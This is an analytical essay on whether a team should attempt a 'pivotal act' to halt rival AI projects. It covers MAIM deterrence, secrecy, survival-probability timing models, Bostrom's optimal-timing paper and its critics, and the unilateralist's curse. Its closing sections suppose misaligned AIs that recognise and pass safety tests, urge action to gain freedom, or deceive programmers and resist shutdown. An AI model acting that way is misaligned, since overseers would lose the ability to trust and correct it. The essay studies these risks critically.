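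They called this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on retaliation after an attack, MAIM relies on sabotage before anybody has a superintelligence. A state might begin by secretly spoiling a rival's training runs, then attack its computers openly, and finally fire missiles at its data centres. If every state expects this, none should try to pull decisively ahead. Under the proposal, states would explain their escalation steps in advance, accept inspections and build data centres far from cities.

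A company or government preparing to disable everyone else's chips would be making an obvious bid for dominance. If Hendrycks and his co-authors are right, rivals who found out would try to sabotage it first.

### Red lines that nobody can see

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) judges the proposal by the usual conditions for deterrence, which include that states agree on what counts as crossing the line and can see when somebody crosses it. Hendrycks's suggested line is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs do AI research without human involvement. MIRI thinks this comes dangerously late, because the recursion might produce a decisive weapon before anybody could respond. A developer could also approach the line in steps so small that none would justify an attack. Inspections would help, but states are supposed to win them by threatening to attack a rival that crosses the line,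 and MIRI points out that without inspections they can't tell whether a rival has crossed it.

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a rival's AI progress is hard to observe. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter as much and leave nothing to photograph. Senior American officials said they were surprised when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, having built it for much less money than American companies spent on theirs. The United States could just as easily see China stockpiling advanced chips for an ordinary cloud computing service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and attack. States would also have reasons to hide or understate their progress, and spying to check on a rival looks much like spying to steal its work.

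Deterrence also requires everybody to believe in it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, thinks each government would have to be confident that its rivals take superintelligence seriously and would attack. States have often let others build nuclear weapons, and North Korea bet correctly that nobody would do enough to stop it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, similarly worry that some decision-maker will always have failed to understand the threat. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that states have typically committed sabotage in wartime, so bombing a data centre would be a dramatic step for countries at peace.

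### Would sabotage lead to war?

MIRI expects sabotage only to delay a rival. Developers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy, and a worm that breaks chips would probably not reach them all before somebody turned off the power. A delay won't make a state give up if it might gain control of the whole world, so to stop it, the other side would have to threaten something worse, such as attacks on targets that have nothing to do with AI. MIRI considers that kind of threat much more likely to escalate out of control.

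Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research institute, is even more critical. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he writes that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He and two colleagues earlier warned that each side would watch the other with near paranoia, in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

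A simple model shows why even a small suspicion might be enough to provoke an attack. Suppose p is the chance that a rival is about to become dominant, and s is the chance that an attack would prevent it. Let D be the harm of living under a dominant rival, and W the harm the attack would cause, including any war that followed. A government that weighs only these factors will attack if p × s × D is greater than W. If D is ten times W and attacks work half the time, it will attack once p passes 20%. If D is fifty times W, it will attack once p passes 4%, and few intelligence agencies could tell whether a secret project had a 4% or a 1% chance of making a rival dominant.

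But if attacks work only 5% of the time and D is ten times W, the government shouldn't attack even if it is certain its rival is about to win. Two of the criticisms therefore partly conflict, because sabotage that rarely works is a poor deterrent but also gives states less reason to strike. War then becomes likely mainly if leaders overestimate what sabotage can do, or are frightened enough to try it anyway. Rendall and colleagues think this kind of misjudgment is a real danger, because nobody can count AI capabilities as they can count missiles, and both sides might enter a war believing they would win.

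Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence itself. States would spy on each other, misread what they found and consider attacking even if nobody had proposed MAIM. MAIM is meant to make this less chaotic by having states say beforehand what would provoke them. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that they might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tried to find out how devastating it would have to be. They add that most forecasters expect a recursion to take months or years to produce a superintelligence, which would leave time to respond.

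Hendrycks and Khoja are right that poor information would be dangerous without MAIM, but it is less clear that announcing threats would help. A warning could make a rival stop, or it could drive the rival to move its computers underground. Hendrycks and Khoja see the expense of such protection as a benefit because it takes money away from research, but a hidden project is also harder to inspect. Mazarr proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects and make themselves less vulnerable to attack. He thinks neither government yet believes it is close to a sudden strategic defeat, so the danger of pre-emption may be fairly low for now. An openly declared plan to shut down every rival would increase that danger.

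### Secret or open?

A group planning a pivotal act has good reasons to keep the plan secret. If rivals learn of it, they can sabotage the project, speed up their own, or persuade a government to seize the AI. But secrecy also keeps out people who might find a mistake. An outside engineer might notice that the AI's definition of a target includes hospital computers, and a diplomat might know that a foreign government would see the first strike as the start of a war. The group could easily miss both problems, particularly if it chose its members for their belief in the plan.

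Secrecy may also force the group to use a more dangerous AI. A reader of *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* described a trade-off between technical and political ability, in which the less a group has of one, the more it needs of the other. Somebody with a perfectly aligned superintelligence wouldn't need allies, and somebody who already ruled the world wouldn't need an AI, but everyone else needs some of both. A secret group can't ask governments to close chip factories or inspect data centres, so it would need a stronger AI, which is harder to align.

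The plan might not stay secret anyway. If each member of a team of 20 has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that it stays secret for three years is about 55%. With 200 members, it is about 0.2%. Rivals who uncovered a hidden plan would probably fear it more than one they had known about from the start, and would have little reason to believe the group's assurances that it meant to give up its power afterwards.

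Openness also has risks. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) describes a result from game theory in which players who know too much about a rival's progress spend less on safety, which makes a catastrophe more likely. This is a reason to be careful about publishing how close a project is to success, but not a reason to hide the project's purpose.

Confidential review, which OpenAI accepted in a limited form after the Hugging Face attack, may not solve this problem. A reviewer who discovered a plan to disable every other developer would have a strong reason to warn somebody, and one who could be relied on to keep quiet might be too sympathetic to be much of a check.

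A group of governments would have less difficulty. It could openly give some agency the job of shutting down dangerous AI, with rules about when it may act, and keep only the operational details secret. This would be close to the arrangement Critch supports. MIRI recounts that Yudkowsky proposed something similar in 2023, an international agreement whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. Countries outside the agreement would at least know what might provoke an attack, though a country determined to build a superintelligence could use the warning to hide its data centres.

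## How does the risk of acting compare with the risk of waiting?

In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander agreed that it isn't necessarily a good idea to found a company in order to commit a pivotal act. But he thought a well-meaning team that found itself with an AI able to stop every competing project should perhaps take the opportunity. Somebody had objected that such a team might rush ahead without being sure its AI was aligned. Alexander agreed that this would be very dangerous, but called it "a job for normal cost-benefit calculation". He thought the team should compare the risk that its own AI is unaligned if it acts now with the risk that somebody else builds an unaligned one while it waits.

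The team has to decide whether an attempt is ever worth making and, if so, when. Nobody has measured the probabilities, so the numbers in the worked examples are illustrative.

### Is an attempt worth making at all?

Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds, r the chance that humanity survives if nobody makes one, and k the chance that humanity survives after a failed attempt. If success guarantees survival, making the attempt gives humanity a chance of s + (1 − s)k. This is better than r when

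s > (r − k) / (1 − k).

Someone who expects near-certain doom might put r at 2% and k at zero. An attempt is then worth making if it has more than a 2% chance of success. Someone more hopeful might think humanity has an 80% chance without an attempt and a 50% chance after a failed one. The attempt would then need more than a 60% chance of success. These two people could agree on how likely the AI is to work and still disagree about whether to use it.

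A failed attempt lowers humanity's chance of survival by r − k, and a successful one raises it by 1 − r. For the pessimist, that means a gain of 98 percentage points from success and a loss of two from failure, so almost any attempt looks worth the risk. The optimist sees a gain of 20 points and a loss of 30.

The table shows the chance of success an attempt needs at different levels of r, depending on how much damage a failure does.

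| Chance of survival with no attempt | If failure kills everyone | If failure halves that chance | If failure cuts that chance by a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 20% | 11% | 2% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 9% |
| 80% | 80% | 67% | 29% |

The last column shows why an optimist might still support some attempts. If the AI can fail only by being too weak, and its makers can call off the attempt quietly, failure does little harm, so the attempt may be worth making even if success is fairly unlikely. If the AI might seize control, the attempt belongs in the first column.

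In the earlier example of six conditions, the attempt had a 26% chance of success. The pessimist would gladly accept those odds, since 26% is thirteen times 2%. Acting would lower the optimist's chance of survival from 80% to 63%.

The pessimist's bar rises if failure could be worse than extinction. Suppose survival counts as 1 and extinction as 0, and a failed attempt has a 1% chance of producing a future that counts as −10 and otherwise kills everyone. The average value of failure is then −0.1, and using that in place of k raises the bar from 2% to about 11%. With a 10% chance of such a future, the bar would be 51%.

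### When should the team act?

An attempt that is better than never acting may still be a mistake today if it would be much safer in a year. A pessimist whose attempt has a 5% chance of success should prefer it to never acting, but should wait if another year of safety work would raise the chance to 30% and no rival is close.

Let s(t) be the chance of success if the team acts after t years. Let h be the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a rival builds powerful AI, given that none has done so yet. From here on, r is the chance that humanity survives the rival's AI. For simplicity, let k be zero, so a failed attempt kills everyone.

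Suppose the team plans to act after T years and h is constant. The chance that no rival arrives before then is e^(−hT). If none does, the attempt succeeds with probability s(T). If one does, humanity survives with probability r. The overall chance of survival is

r(1 − e^(−hT)) + s(T)e^(−hT).

Waiting slightly longer raises the chance of success at a rate of s′(t) a year. It also exposes the team to a chance h a year that a rival gets there first, and humanity then has a chance of r where it could have had s(t). The team should therefore wait while

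s′(t) > h(s(t) − r).

Suppose s(t) = 1 − 0.7e^(−0.2t) and r = 0.2. An immediate attempt has a 30% chance of success, and safety work reduces the chance of failure by about 18% a year. If h is 0.10, waiting at first adds 14 percentage points a year to the chance of success, while exposure to rivals takes away only one point a year. The gain shrinks as the easy progress runs out, and the loss grows as the team's own chance of success rises. After about 4.8 years the gain and the loss are both 5.3 points a year, and the team should act.

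| Hazard rate per year | Even chance that a rival has arrived by | Best wait | Chance of success at that point | Chance a rival arrives first | Overall chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 23 years | 9.5 years | 90% | 25% | 72% |
| 0.10 | 7 years | 4.8 years | 73% | 38% | 53% |
| 0.43 | 1.6 years | 1.2 years | 45% | 41% | 35% |

Acting at once gives 30% in every row, and never acting gives 20%, because a rival eventually arrives. Fast rivals therefore make the situation much worse, but in this example the team should still wait unless h is at least 1.4 a year, meaning that it expects a rival in about eight and a half months or less on average.

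Somebody who thinks a rival's AI would probably be safe should wait longer. With h at 0.10, raising r from 20% to 60% lengthens the best wait from 4.8 years to 8.3, because being overtaken is less dangerous.

The team may misjudge how fast its rivals are. This table shows humanity's overall chance of survival for each combination of the three waits and three hazard rates.

| Planned wait | True rate 0.03 | True rate 0.10 | True rate 0.43 |
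|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 years | 44% | 42% | 35% |
| 4.8 years | 66% | 53% | 27% |
| 9.5 years | 72% | 47% | 21% |

A team that rushes because it wrongly fears fast rivals gives up 28 percentage points, compared with 14 for a team that waits 9.5 years because it wrongly expects slow ones. If the three rates for rivals seem equally likely, the middle wait does best on average, at 49%. These results depend on how quickly safety improves, so they aren't a general rule.

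The team can also revise its estimate while it waits. If it initially considers the three rates equally likely and then sees no rival for two years, the chance that the fastest rate is correct falls from 33% to 19%. But the team would need to see its rivals' progress, and a secret project could leave it falsely reassured.

### What if the act only buys time?

We have assumed so far that humanity survives if the act succeeds. But if the act only halts rival projects for a while, someone still has to make powerful AI safe before the halt ends. Let q be the chance that humanity survives after a successful act of this kind. The attempt is then worth making when s > (r − k)/(q − k), provided q is greater than k.

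With r at 20% and k at zero, a team with a 30% chance of success shouldn't act immediately unless q is above 67%. In the example above, safety work takes about 3.7 years to raise the chance of using AI safely from 30% to 67%. If the chance of survival after the halt follows the same path, attempting a halt shorter than that would leave humanity worse off than making no attempt, because the delay would be too short to justify risking everyone's lives.

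The best wait is also longer when acting only buys time. If q is 50% and h is 0.10, it is about 6.3 years instead of 4.8, and the overall chance of survival is 31% instead of 53%. Acting at once would give a 15% chance, compared with 20% for never acting. A team that can only buy time should therefore be pickier about its own AI, since it gains less from using it.

The calculation overstates the benefit of such an act if the act makes people hide their work or refuse to cooperate, because safety research may then go more slowly during the halt than before.

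### How soon might a rival arrive?

If a rival's arrival has a constant hazard rate of h per year, there is an even chance that the rival arrives within 0.69/h years. Dividing 0.69 by the number of years until a forecast's even-chance date therefore gives a rough hazard rate. The rates derived this way span a very wide range.

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is at the slow end, with the median expert expecting AGI by 2050. From late 2026, that implies a hazard rate of about 0.03 per year. The experts were forecasting when more than half of the institute's own panel would agree that AGI exists, which might be years after the first dangerous system appears. The date also assumes that the panel will agree before 2100, so anyone who thinks it may not would need a lower rate.

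The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, expects its milestones much sooner. Its main milestone is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for this was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. Measured from late 2026, these dates correspond to rates of about 0.43 and 0.19.

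The group's August follow-up, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved the dates slightly earlier. It compared real progress with AI 2027, a scenario the group had published the year before. If progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, or in early 2028 at 60%. The third forecaster, Brendan, was more cautious than the group's model and gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. These figures imply a rate of about 0.27 a year until 2030 and 0.14 afterwards. The rate falls because, if nobody has built one by 2030, the task is probably harder than it looked.

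These forecasts are for different milestones. An AI that replaces programmers may be a long way from one that can kill everybody or disable every rival. The group also forecasts a more demanding milestone, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but even that might not be enough for a pivotal act. Its August forecasts assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. If governments slow development, the real hazard rate would be lower.

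Forecasters also change their minds quickly. In the first three months of 2026, Kokotajlo moved his date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The implied hazard rate rose from roughly 0.18 to 0.31, which in the example shortens the best wait from about three years to under two. Among the forecasters tracked in *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026), all but one of those who revised their dates during 2025 moved them later, while everyone who did so between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. A team that took its hazard rate from published forecasts could have reached different answers, a few months apart, about how long to wait without learning anything new about its own AI.

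A more basic problem with all these figures is that they estimate when the first developer will reach a milestone. A team able to carry out a pivotal act has already reached it and needs to know when the second developer will. Alexander pointed out that having such an AI should change the team's mind about its rivals, because it would show that powerful AI was possible now, that other developers were probably close behind, and that existing regulation hadn't stopped at least one project.

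Yudkowsky's estimate that the leaders would be ahead by three months to two years is therefore closer to what the team needs. If those are average times until the first rival arrives, the hazard rate is between 0.5 and 4 a year. In the example, the team does best to wait about a year at the lower rate and to act immediately at the higher one. So even someone who accepts the experts' date of 2050 for AGI might think a team should act within a year of building it.

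### State risk and step risk

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes two kinds of risk, which helps to separate the risk of waiting from the risk of acting. A state risk comes from remaining in a vulnerable condition, and it builds up with time. For example, every year in which countries have nuclear weapons adds to the chance of nuclear war. A step risk comes from making a dangerous transition, such as switching on the first superintelligence. It arrives all at once, and taking longer to get there reduces it only if people use the time to make the transition safer.

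An attempted pivotal act carries a one-time risk, while the risk of waiting for a rival accumulates for as long as the wait lasts. In the simple model, the risk from waiting is h times the chance that the rival's AI kills everyone.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) is about whether humanity should delay superintelligence. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. He compared this with the state risks that an aligned superintelligence could remove, such as asteroids, natural pandemics, climate change and nuclear war, which he put at about 0.003% a year in total, using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord. A year's delay would therefore prevent about 300 times as much risk as it added. He thought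 humanity could wait a thousand years if these were the only other dangers.

McAleese thought the risks from other new technologies were a stronger reason to hurry. Ord estimates that engineered pandemics and other unprecedented dangers have about an 8% chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, close to his 10% for AI. An aligned superintelligence might help humanity survive them if it came first. But spread evenly over a century, 8% is only 0.08% a year, so McAleese's estimate of the yearly gain from alignment research would still favour some delay.

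This reasoning treats superintelligence as a single event that humanity can postpone, but a team considering a pivotal act can postpone only its own part. If rivals have about a 10% chance each year of building superintelligence, and the chance of surviving it is 20%, waiting carries a risk of about 8% a year, more than 2,500 times McAleese's figure for state risk. So even when the world as a whole has an overwhelming case for waiting, a single developer may have a weak one. If rivals slowed down, the team would have a stronger case for waiting.

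### Bostrom's optimal timing

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) examines when people should launch a superintelligence, given that they will go on dying of old age and disease until they do. The paper is useful here because it works out in detail what is lost by waiting when the alternative is a dangerous step, though it is not about pivotal acts. The launch it considers would bring a superintelligence into general use, including in medicine, whereas a pivotal act might use an AI for one task that stops other developers. The formal models also leave out rivals.

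Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than to playing Russian roulette, because about 170,000 people already die every day. He considers only the interests of people now alive and sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds.

His first model compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one. The average person has about 40 years left to live. If a superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching would then raise average life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone is below 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years averages out to 42 years. If the AI extended remaining life expectancy to only 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

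The second model lets people wait while safety work lowers the risk. Let p be the initial chance of catastrophe and g the rate at which it falls. Let m₀ be the present death rate of one in 40 a year, and m₁ the rate of one in 1,400 after a successful launch. The best time to launch is

t = (1/g) ln[p(m₀ + g)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or immediately if this comes out negative. The table gives some of Bostrom's results.

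| Yearly fall in risk | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. If progress is fast, the safety work is soon finished, and if it is slow, waiting does little to reduce the risk. The example with rivals shows the same pattern. At a hazard rate of 0.10, the best wait is about two and a half years if safety work reduces the risk of failure by 2% a year, over five years if the reduction is 5%, and about three years if it is 40%.

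The two calculations behave alike because they have the same structure. If s(t) is the chance that a launch goes well, Bostrom's formula amounts to waiting while s′(t) is greater than m₀s(t) − m₁. The ordinary death rate of 0.025 a year replaces the hazard rate. It is slightly below even the 0.03 implied by an AGI date of 2050, so if rivals are moving quickly, ordinary deaths hardly affect when a team should act. If rivals are slow, deaths could matter about as much as rivals, at least to someone who shares Bostrom's focus on people now alive.

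But ordinary deaths don't always count in favour of a pivotal act. If an act halted AI for fifty years without curing any diseases, the deaths Bostrom wants AI to prevent would continue. On his assumptions, that would be a very large loss even if the halt worked perfectly.

In Bostrom's model, if the initial risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. Valuing future years less, at a discount of 3% a year, lengthens the wait to 11.3 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years. Adding a typical aversion to gambling with one's life raises it to 8.4 years, when the remaining chance of catastrophe is 21%.

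### A safety windfall?

The most relevant of Bostrom's models for a pivotal act separates the time before AGI exists from the time after. Researchers can learn much more about a dangerous system once they have it, because they can test it directly and have it help with the safety work. Bostrom calls this a "safety windfall". In his examples, the risk falls by 70% a year for the first few months, then 25% a year for another year, and more slowly after that. The best pause usually lasts between a few months and a few years. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to get to AGI quickly and then be prepared to slow down before using it fully.

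Some of Alexander's fellow commenters made a similar suggestion in 2022. One thought that a developer with its first AGI should spend more time using it to solve alignment before attempting a pivotal act. If Bostrom is right about the windfall, this could be worth doing even with a rival three months behind. At a hazard rate of 4 a year, acting at once is best in the earlier example. If the risk of failure instead falls at a rate of 70% a year, the best wait is about six weeks. This raises the overall chance of survival only from 30% to 32%, because a rival could appear during those six weeks.

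Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leader to pause and use some of its lead to work on safety. Such a pause needs no new regulator, and it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. He also notes that it is unclear who is ahead now and that any lead is a few months. The leader can therefore pause only briefly unless its competitors agree to stop as well.

He then adds safety tests, in which the AI fails with a probability equal to its actual risk of causing a catastrophe. The team launches early if the AI keeps passing and waits if it keeps failing, rather than choosing a date in advance. In one of his scenarios, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2. In another, it lengthens the wait from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the risk at launch from 20% to 17%.

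A team planning a pivotal act should probably do the same, but the tests would have to be informative. In Bostrom's model, a dangerous AI fails tests more often than a safe one. But a dangerous AI might pass them all if it could recognise when it was being tested, as some of the newest models may already do. The team would then learn very little from a pass, and if it planned to act after several passes, it would act too soon.

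### Objections to Bostrom's paper

Much of the criticism of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is about which people it counts. On LessWrong, Oliver Habryka, who heads the team that runs the site, objected to giving no weight to future people. He compared this to asking what somebody should do if they want to live and don't mind killing others. He also argued that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality and probably driven humanity extinct long ago.

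Bostrom replied that he wasn't endorsing the view as a complete guide to action. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that it is worth working out what each part implies. He also argued that governments come closer to benefiting their current citizens than to benefiting all possible future people equally. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding whether humanity goes extinct, and objected that the paper often states its conclusions without repeating the assumption they depend on.

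Habryka is right that the assumption matters a lot. Bostrom mentions an earlier model that counts only humanity's survival and weighs the danger of launching against the background risk of extinction from other causes. If safety work lowers the danger by 10% a year and the background risk is 0.1% a year, that model has people wait until the chance of catastrophe has fallen to about 1%. Bostrom's basic model also counts everybody who dies during the wait, and with the same safety progress it has them launch at about 19%. Bostrom had also planned to analyse the question in terms of reducing existential risk, but left that for later work.

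The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that the paper misrepresents what even people now alive want. They want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they understand, but a count of healthy years includes none of this. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, but thought concern for children favoured waiting and concern for parents favoured hurrying, so the two might roughly cancel out. His reply addresses the point about families better than the point about the world ending, which he said belonged in the analysis he had set aside.

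One reader pointed out that a 97% chance that everybody dies has the same effect on average life expectancy as certainly killing 97% of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. The reader argued that most people would find the second deal horrible, and that the first is worse for anyone who cares at all about future generations. Bostrom answered that the 97% figure shows only when life expectancy goes up, not which risks are acceptable. He added that killing some people in a lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers match.

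Another reader thought the choice between ordinary life, long life and death left out a fourth possibility, in which a few powerful people control the AI and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. A different reader suggested that anybody willing to accept such long odds for a longer life should put the effort into cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them), because its failure wouldn't kill anyone else. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or in treating ageing would make it better to wait longer for superintelligence. He thought existing freezing methods might already be good enough, but very few people use them.

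The mathematician Olle Häggström responds more angrily in *Full speed ahead!* He accepts that Bostrom states his restriction openly, but thinks the restriction lets Bostrom avoid responsibility for a reckless conclusion. He dreads the paper reaching policymakers and worries that it will encourage Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to press ahead even faster. He also objects that the paper never mentions consent. Even he thinks requiring every person on Earth to agree may be too much, because it would amount to a ban, but he considers it reasonable to ask for the support of a solid majority of the world's population before anybody launches a superintelligence. A team planning a pivotal act in secret couldn't ask for that support without revealing the plan to its rivals.

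## Can those able to act be trusted to judge when?

Alexander left the choice between acting and waiting to ordinary cost-benefit calculation, then asked whether there was any reason to think teams would be systematically biased in making it. There are several, and one applies even if no individual team is biased.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose several teams could each carry out the same act, all of them want what is best for everyone, and each decides for itself. The act happens if even one team favours it, so the team most optimistic about it decides for everybody. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

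For example, suppose an act has a true value of −1, where zero means that acting and not acting are equally good. Each team's estimate is the true value plus a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1. A team acts if its estimate is positive, so it has to overestimate the value by more than 1, which happens 16% of the time. With N independent and equally careful teams, the chance that at least one acts is about 1 − 0.841^N, which is 58% for five teams and 82% for ten.

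Something like this happened in Australia in 1859. Many people could have released European rabbits there, and it took only one, a landowner named Thomas Austin who thought a few rabbits could do little harm. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

The curse is strongest when the errors are large compared with the harm. If the act's value were −3 and the errors stayed the same size, the chance of any of five teams acting would be less than 1%. But informed people disagree widely about whether humanity would survive without a pivotal act, so a team's errors could easily be as large as the harm.

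The teams' errors probably wouldn't be independent either. If they all relied on the same flawed test of alignment, they would tend to be right or wrong together. If their estimates were identical, ten teams would make the mistake 16% of the time, the same as one team. Shared errors therefore weaken the curse, but they also make agreement among the teams less reassuring.

Teams would probably become able to act at different times, so the first might have no other team to compare itself with. If it correctly decided that the act was too dangerous, the second team would face the same choice a few months later, and then the third.

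### What could the teams do about it?

Bostrom and colleagues propose three remedies. One is for the teams to share their evidence and reasoning before anybody decides. This may not be enough, because people often still disagree after a full discussion, and some information may be dangerous to share.

Each team could also require a higher estimate before it acts. If the true values of possible acts vary around zero about as much as the errors in the estimates do, the best threshold is 0.54 for two teams and 1 for four. With four teams, raising the threshold to 1 cuts the chance that any of them carries out the act worth −1 from 50% to 9%. The chance that at least one carries out an act worth +1 falls only slightly, from almost 100% to 94%.

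The last remedy is to let the group decide, through existing laws and institutions or by a vote. A team could still believe the group was wrong, as long as it complied. If the five teams in the example took a majority vote, they would approve the harmful act only 3% of the time. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the curse, because height is unrelated to optimism.

A vote restricted to teams that could perform a pivotal act would favour enthusiasts, because it would leave out any developers who had decided years earlier that such an act was a bad idea and never built an AI that could perform one. It would also leave out nearly everyone the act would affect.

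*Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* points out that the teams in the basic model are naive. A more thoughtful team would ask why nobody else had acted. Suppose each of five teams judges correctly 75% of the time, and the act is equally likely to be good or bad. One team's decision matters only if the other four hold back. If they hold back because they think the act is bad, the chance that it is good is under 4%, even when the fifth team's evidence favours it.

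But if every team reasons like this, they all hold back whatever their evidence, and nobody can learn anything from their inaction. The post proposes that teams with favourable evidence act only some of the time. With 15 teams, each would act about 15% of the time. Somebody would still carry out a bad act about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if every team followed its own judgement and 2% if they took a majority vote.

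A team considering a pivotal act could learn even less from its rivals' inaction, because the rivals might not have a powerful enough AI yet. The team would have to ask them what they thought, and that would reveal the plan.

### When one actor can stop a good act

Requiring everyone's consent risks the opposite mistake. If an act is worth +1 and each of five governments can veto it, the chance that at least one wrongly blocks it is also 58%. Any of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution in this way. A coalition that required unanimity before a pivotal act would be less likely to act rashly but might often fail to act when it should. A majority vote reduces both mistakes, if the losing side accepts the result.

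Bostrom and colleagues also concede that history doesn't clearly support discouraging people from acting alone. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret study of the Vietnam War. Most of the officials who could have leaked it presumably thought they shouldn't, so if Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them and followed the result, he would have kept quiet. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* adds examples, including Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved people escape, and Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who correctly judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm.

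These cases are a good reason not to make conformity a general rule, but they offer little support for a pivotal act. Ellsberg and Tubman couldn't have destroyed the world by being wrong, and Petrov helped by declining to raise the alarm. Commenters on the post similarly argued that acting alone might have been good throughout history but become much more dangerous once technology made some mistakes irreversible.

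*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains why the curse often does little damage. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the problem. The curse is more serious for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and Armstrong thought future AI would fall into all three categories. A failed pivotal act might leave nobody able to correct the mistake.

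### Would a team misjudge its own case?

The model assumes that a team is as likely to underestimate an act as to overestimate it. But a team that has spent years building an AI will probably lean towards believing it is safe. Armstrong describes something similar among scientists who made flu viruses more dangerous to study them. When critics worried about an escape, the scientists relied on internal reviews and on reviewers with similar priorities, and defended their field.

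A pivotal act would also give the team power. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), Yudkowsky suggests that humans evolved to believe they would rule better than the people in charge, and to use power for their own benefit once they had it. If so, a team's feeling that it should take control for everyone's sake is weak evidence that it should. The feeling could be sincere, so the members couldn't detect the problem by examining their motives.

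The table shows what happens in the earlier example if every team overestimates the act by an extra 0.5.

| Who decides | Chance of the harmful act with no bias | Chance with a shared bias of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One team | 16% | 31% |
| Any one of five teams | 58% | 84% |
| Any one of ten teams | 82% | 98% |
| A majority of five teams | 3% | 17% |

Voting still helps, but much less when all the voters make the same mistake. This is a reason to include voters who have no AI of their own to defend.

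A shrinking lead is a legitimate reason to act sooner, as the calculations about waiting show, but it adds another bias, because frightened people may exaggerate how close their rivals are. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium might produce an enormous explosion, and he decided to tell nobody. After the war began, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and helped to start the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

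*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes how this pressure could affect people who control AGIs. If whoever attacks first will probably win, each has a reason to strike before the others do, and the danger increases as more people get an AGI. A small group with similar values might instead carry out a pivotal act together, especially if political pressure had already pushed them towards one.

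The team might also ask its AI whether to act. Suppose the team thinks there is a 70% chance that the AI is aligned. Suppose also that acting is the right choice half the time, that an aligned AI would recommend it only then, and that a misaligned AI would always recommend it to get more freedom. If the AI recommends acting, the chance that it is aligned falls to about 54%. The team should therefore trust the AI less after hearing this advice, although an eager team would probably be encouraged by it. Advice to wait would be more reassuring in this example, but a cleverer misaligned AI might give it to win the team's trust.

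In *Ethical Injunctions* (2008), Yudkowsky writes that if an AI whose goals are still being shaped ever decides that deceiving its programmers is right, he would like it to shut itself down without reconsidering. The decision to deceive them would be a sign that something had gone wrong, and an AI that had gone wrong might well talk itself out of shutting down. He admitted he didn't yet know how to build such an AI. A team could adopt a similar rule and stop if it found that it was relying on the AI's own assurances that the AI was safe.

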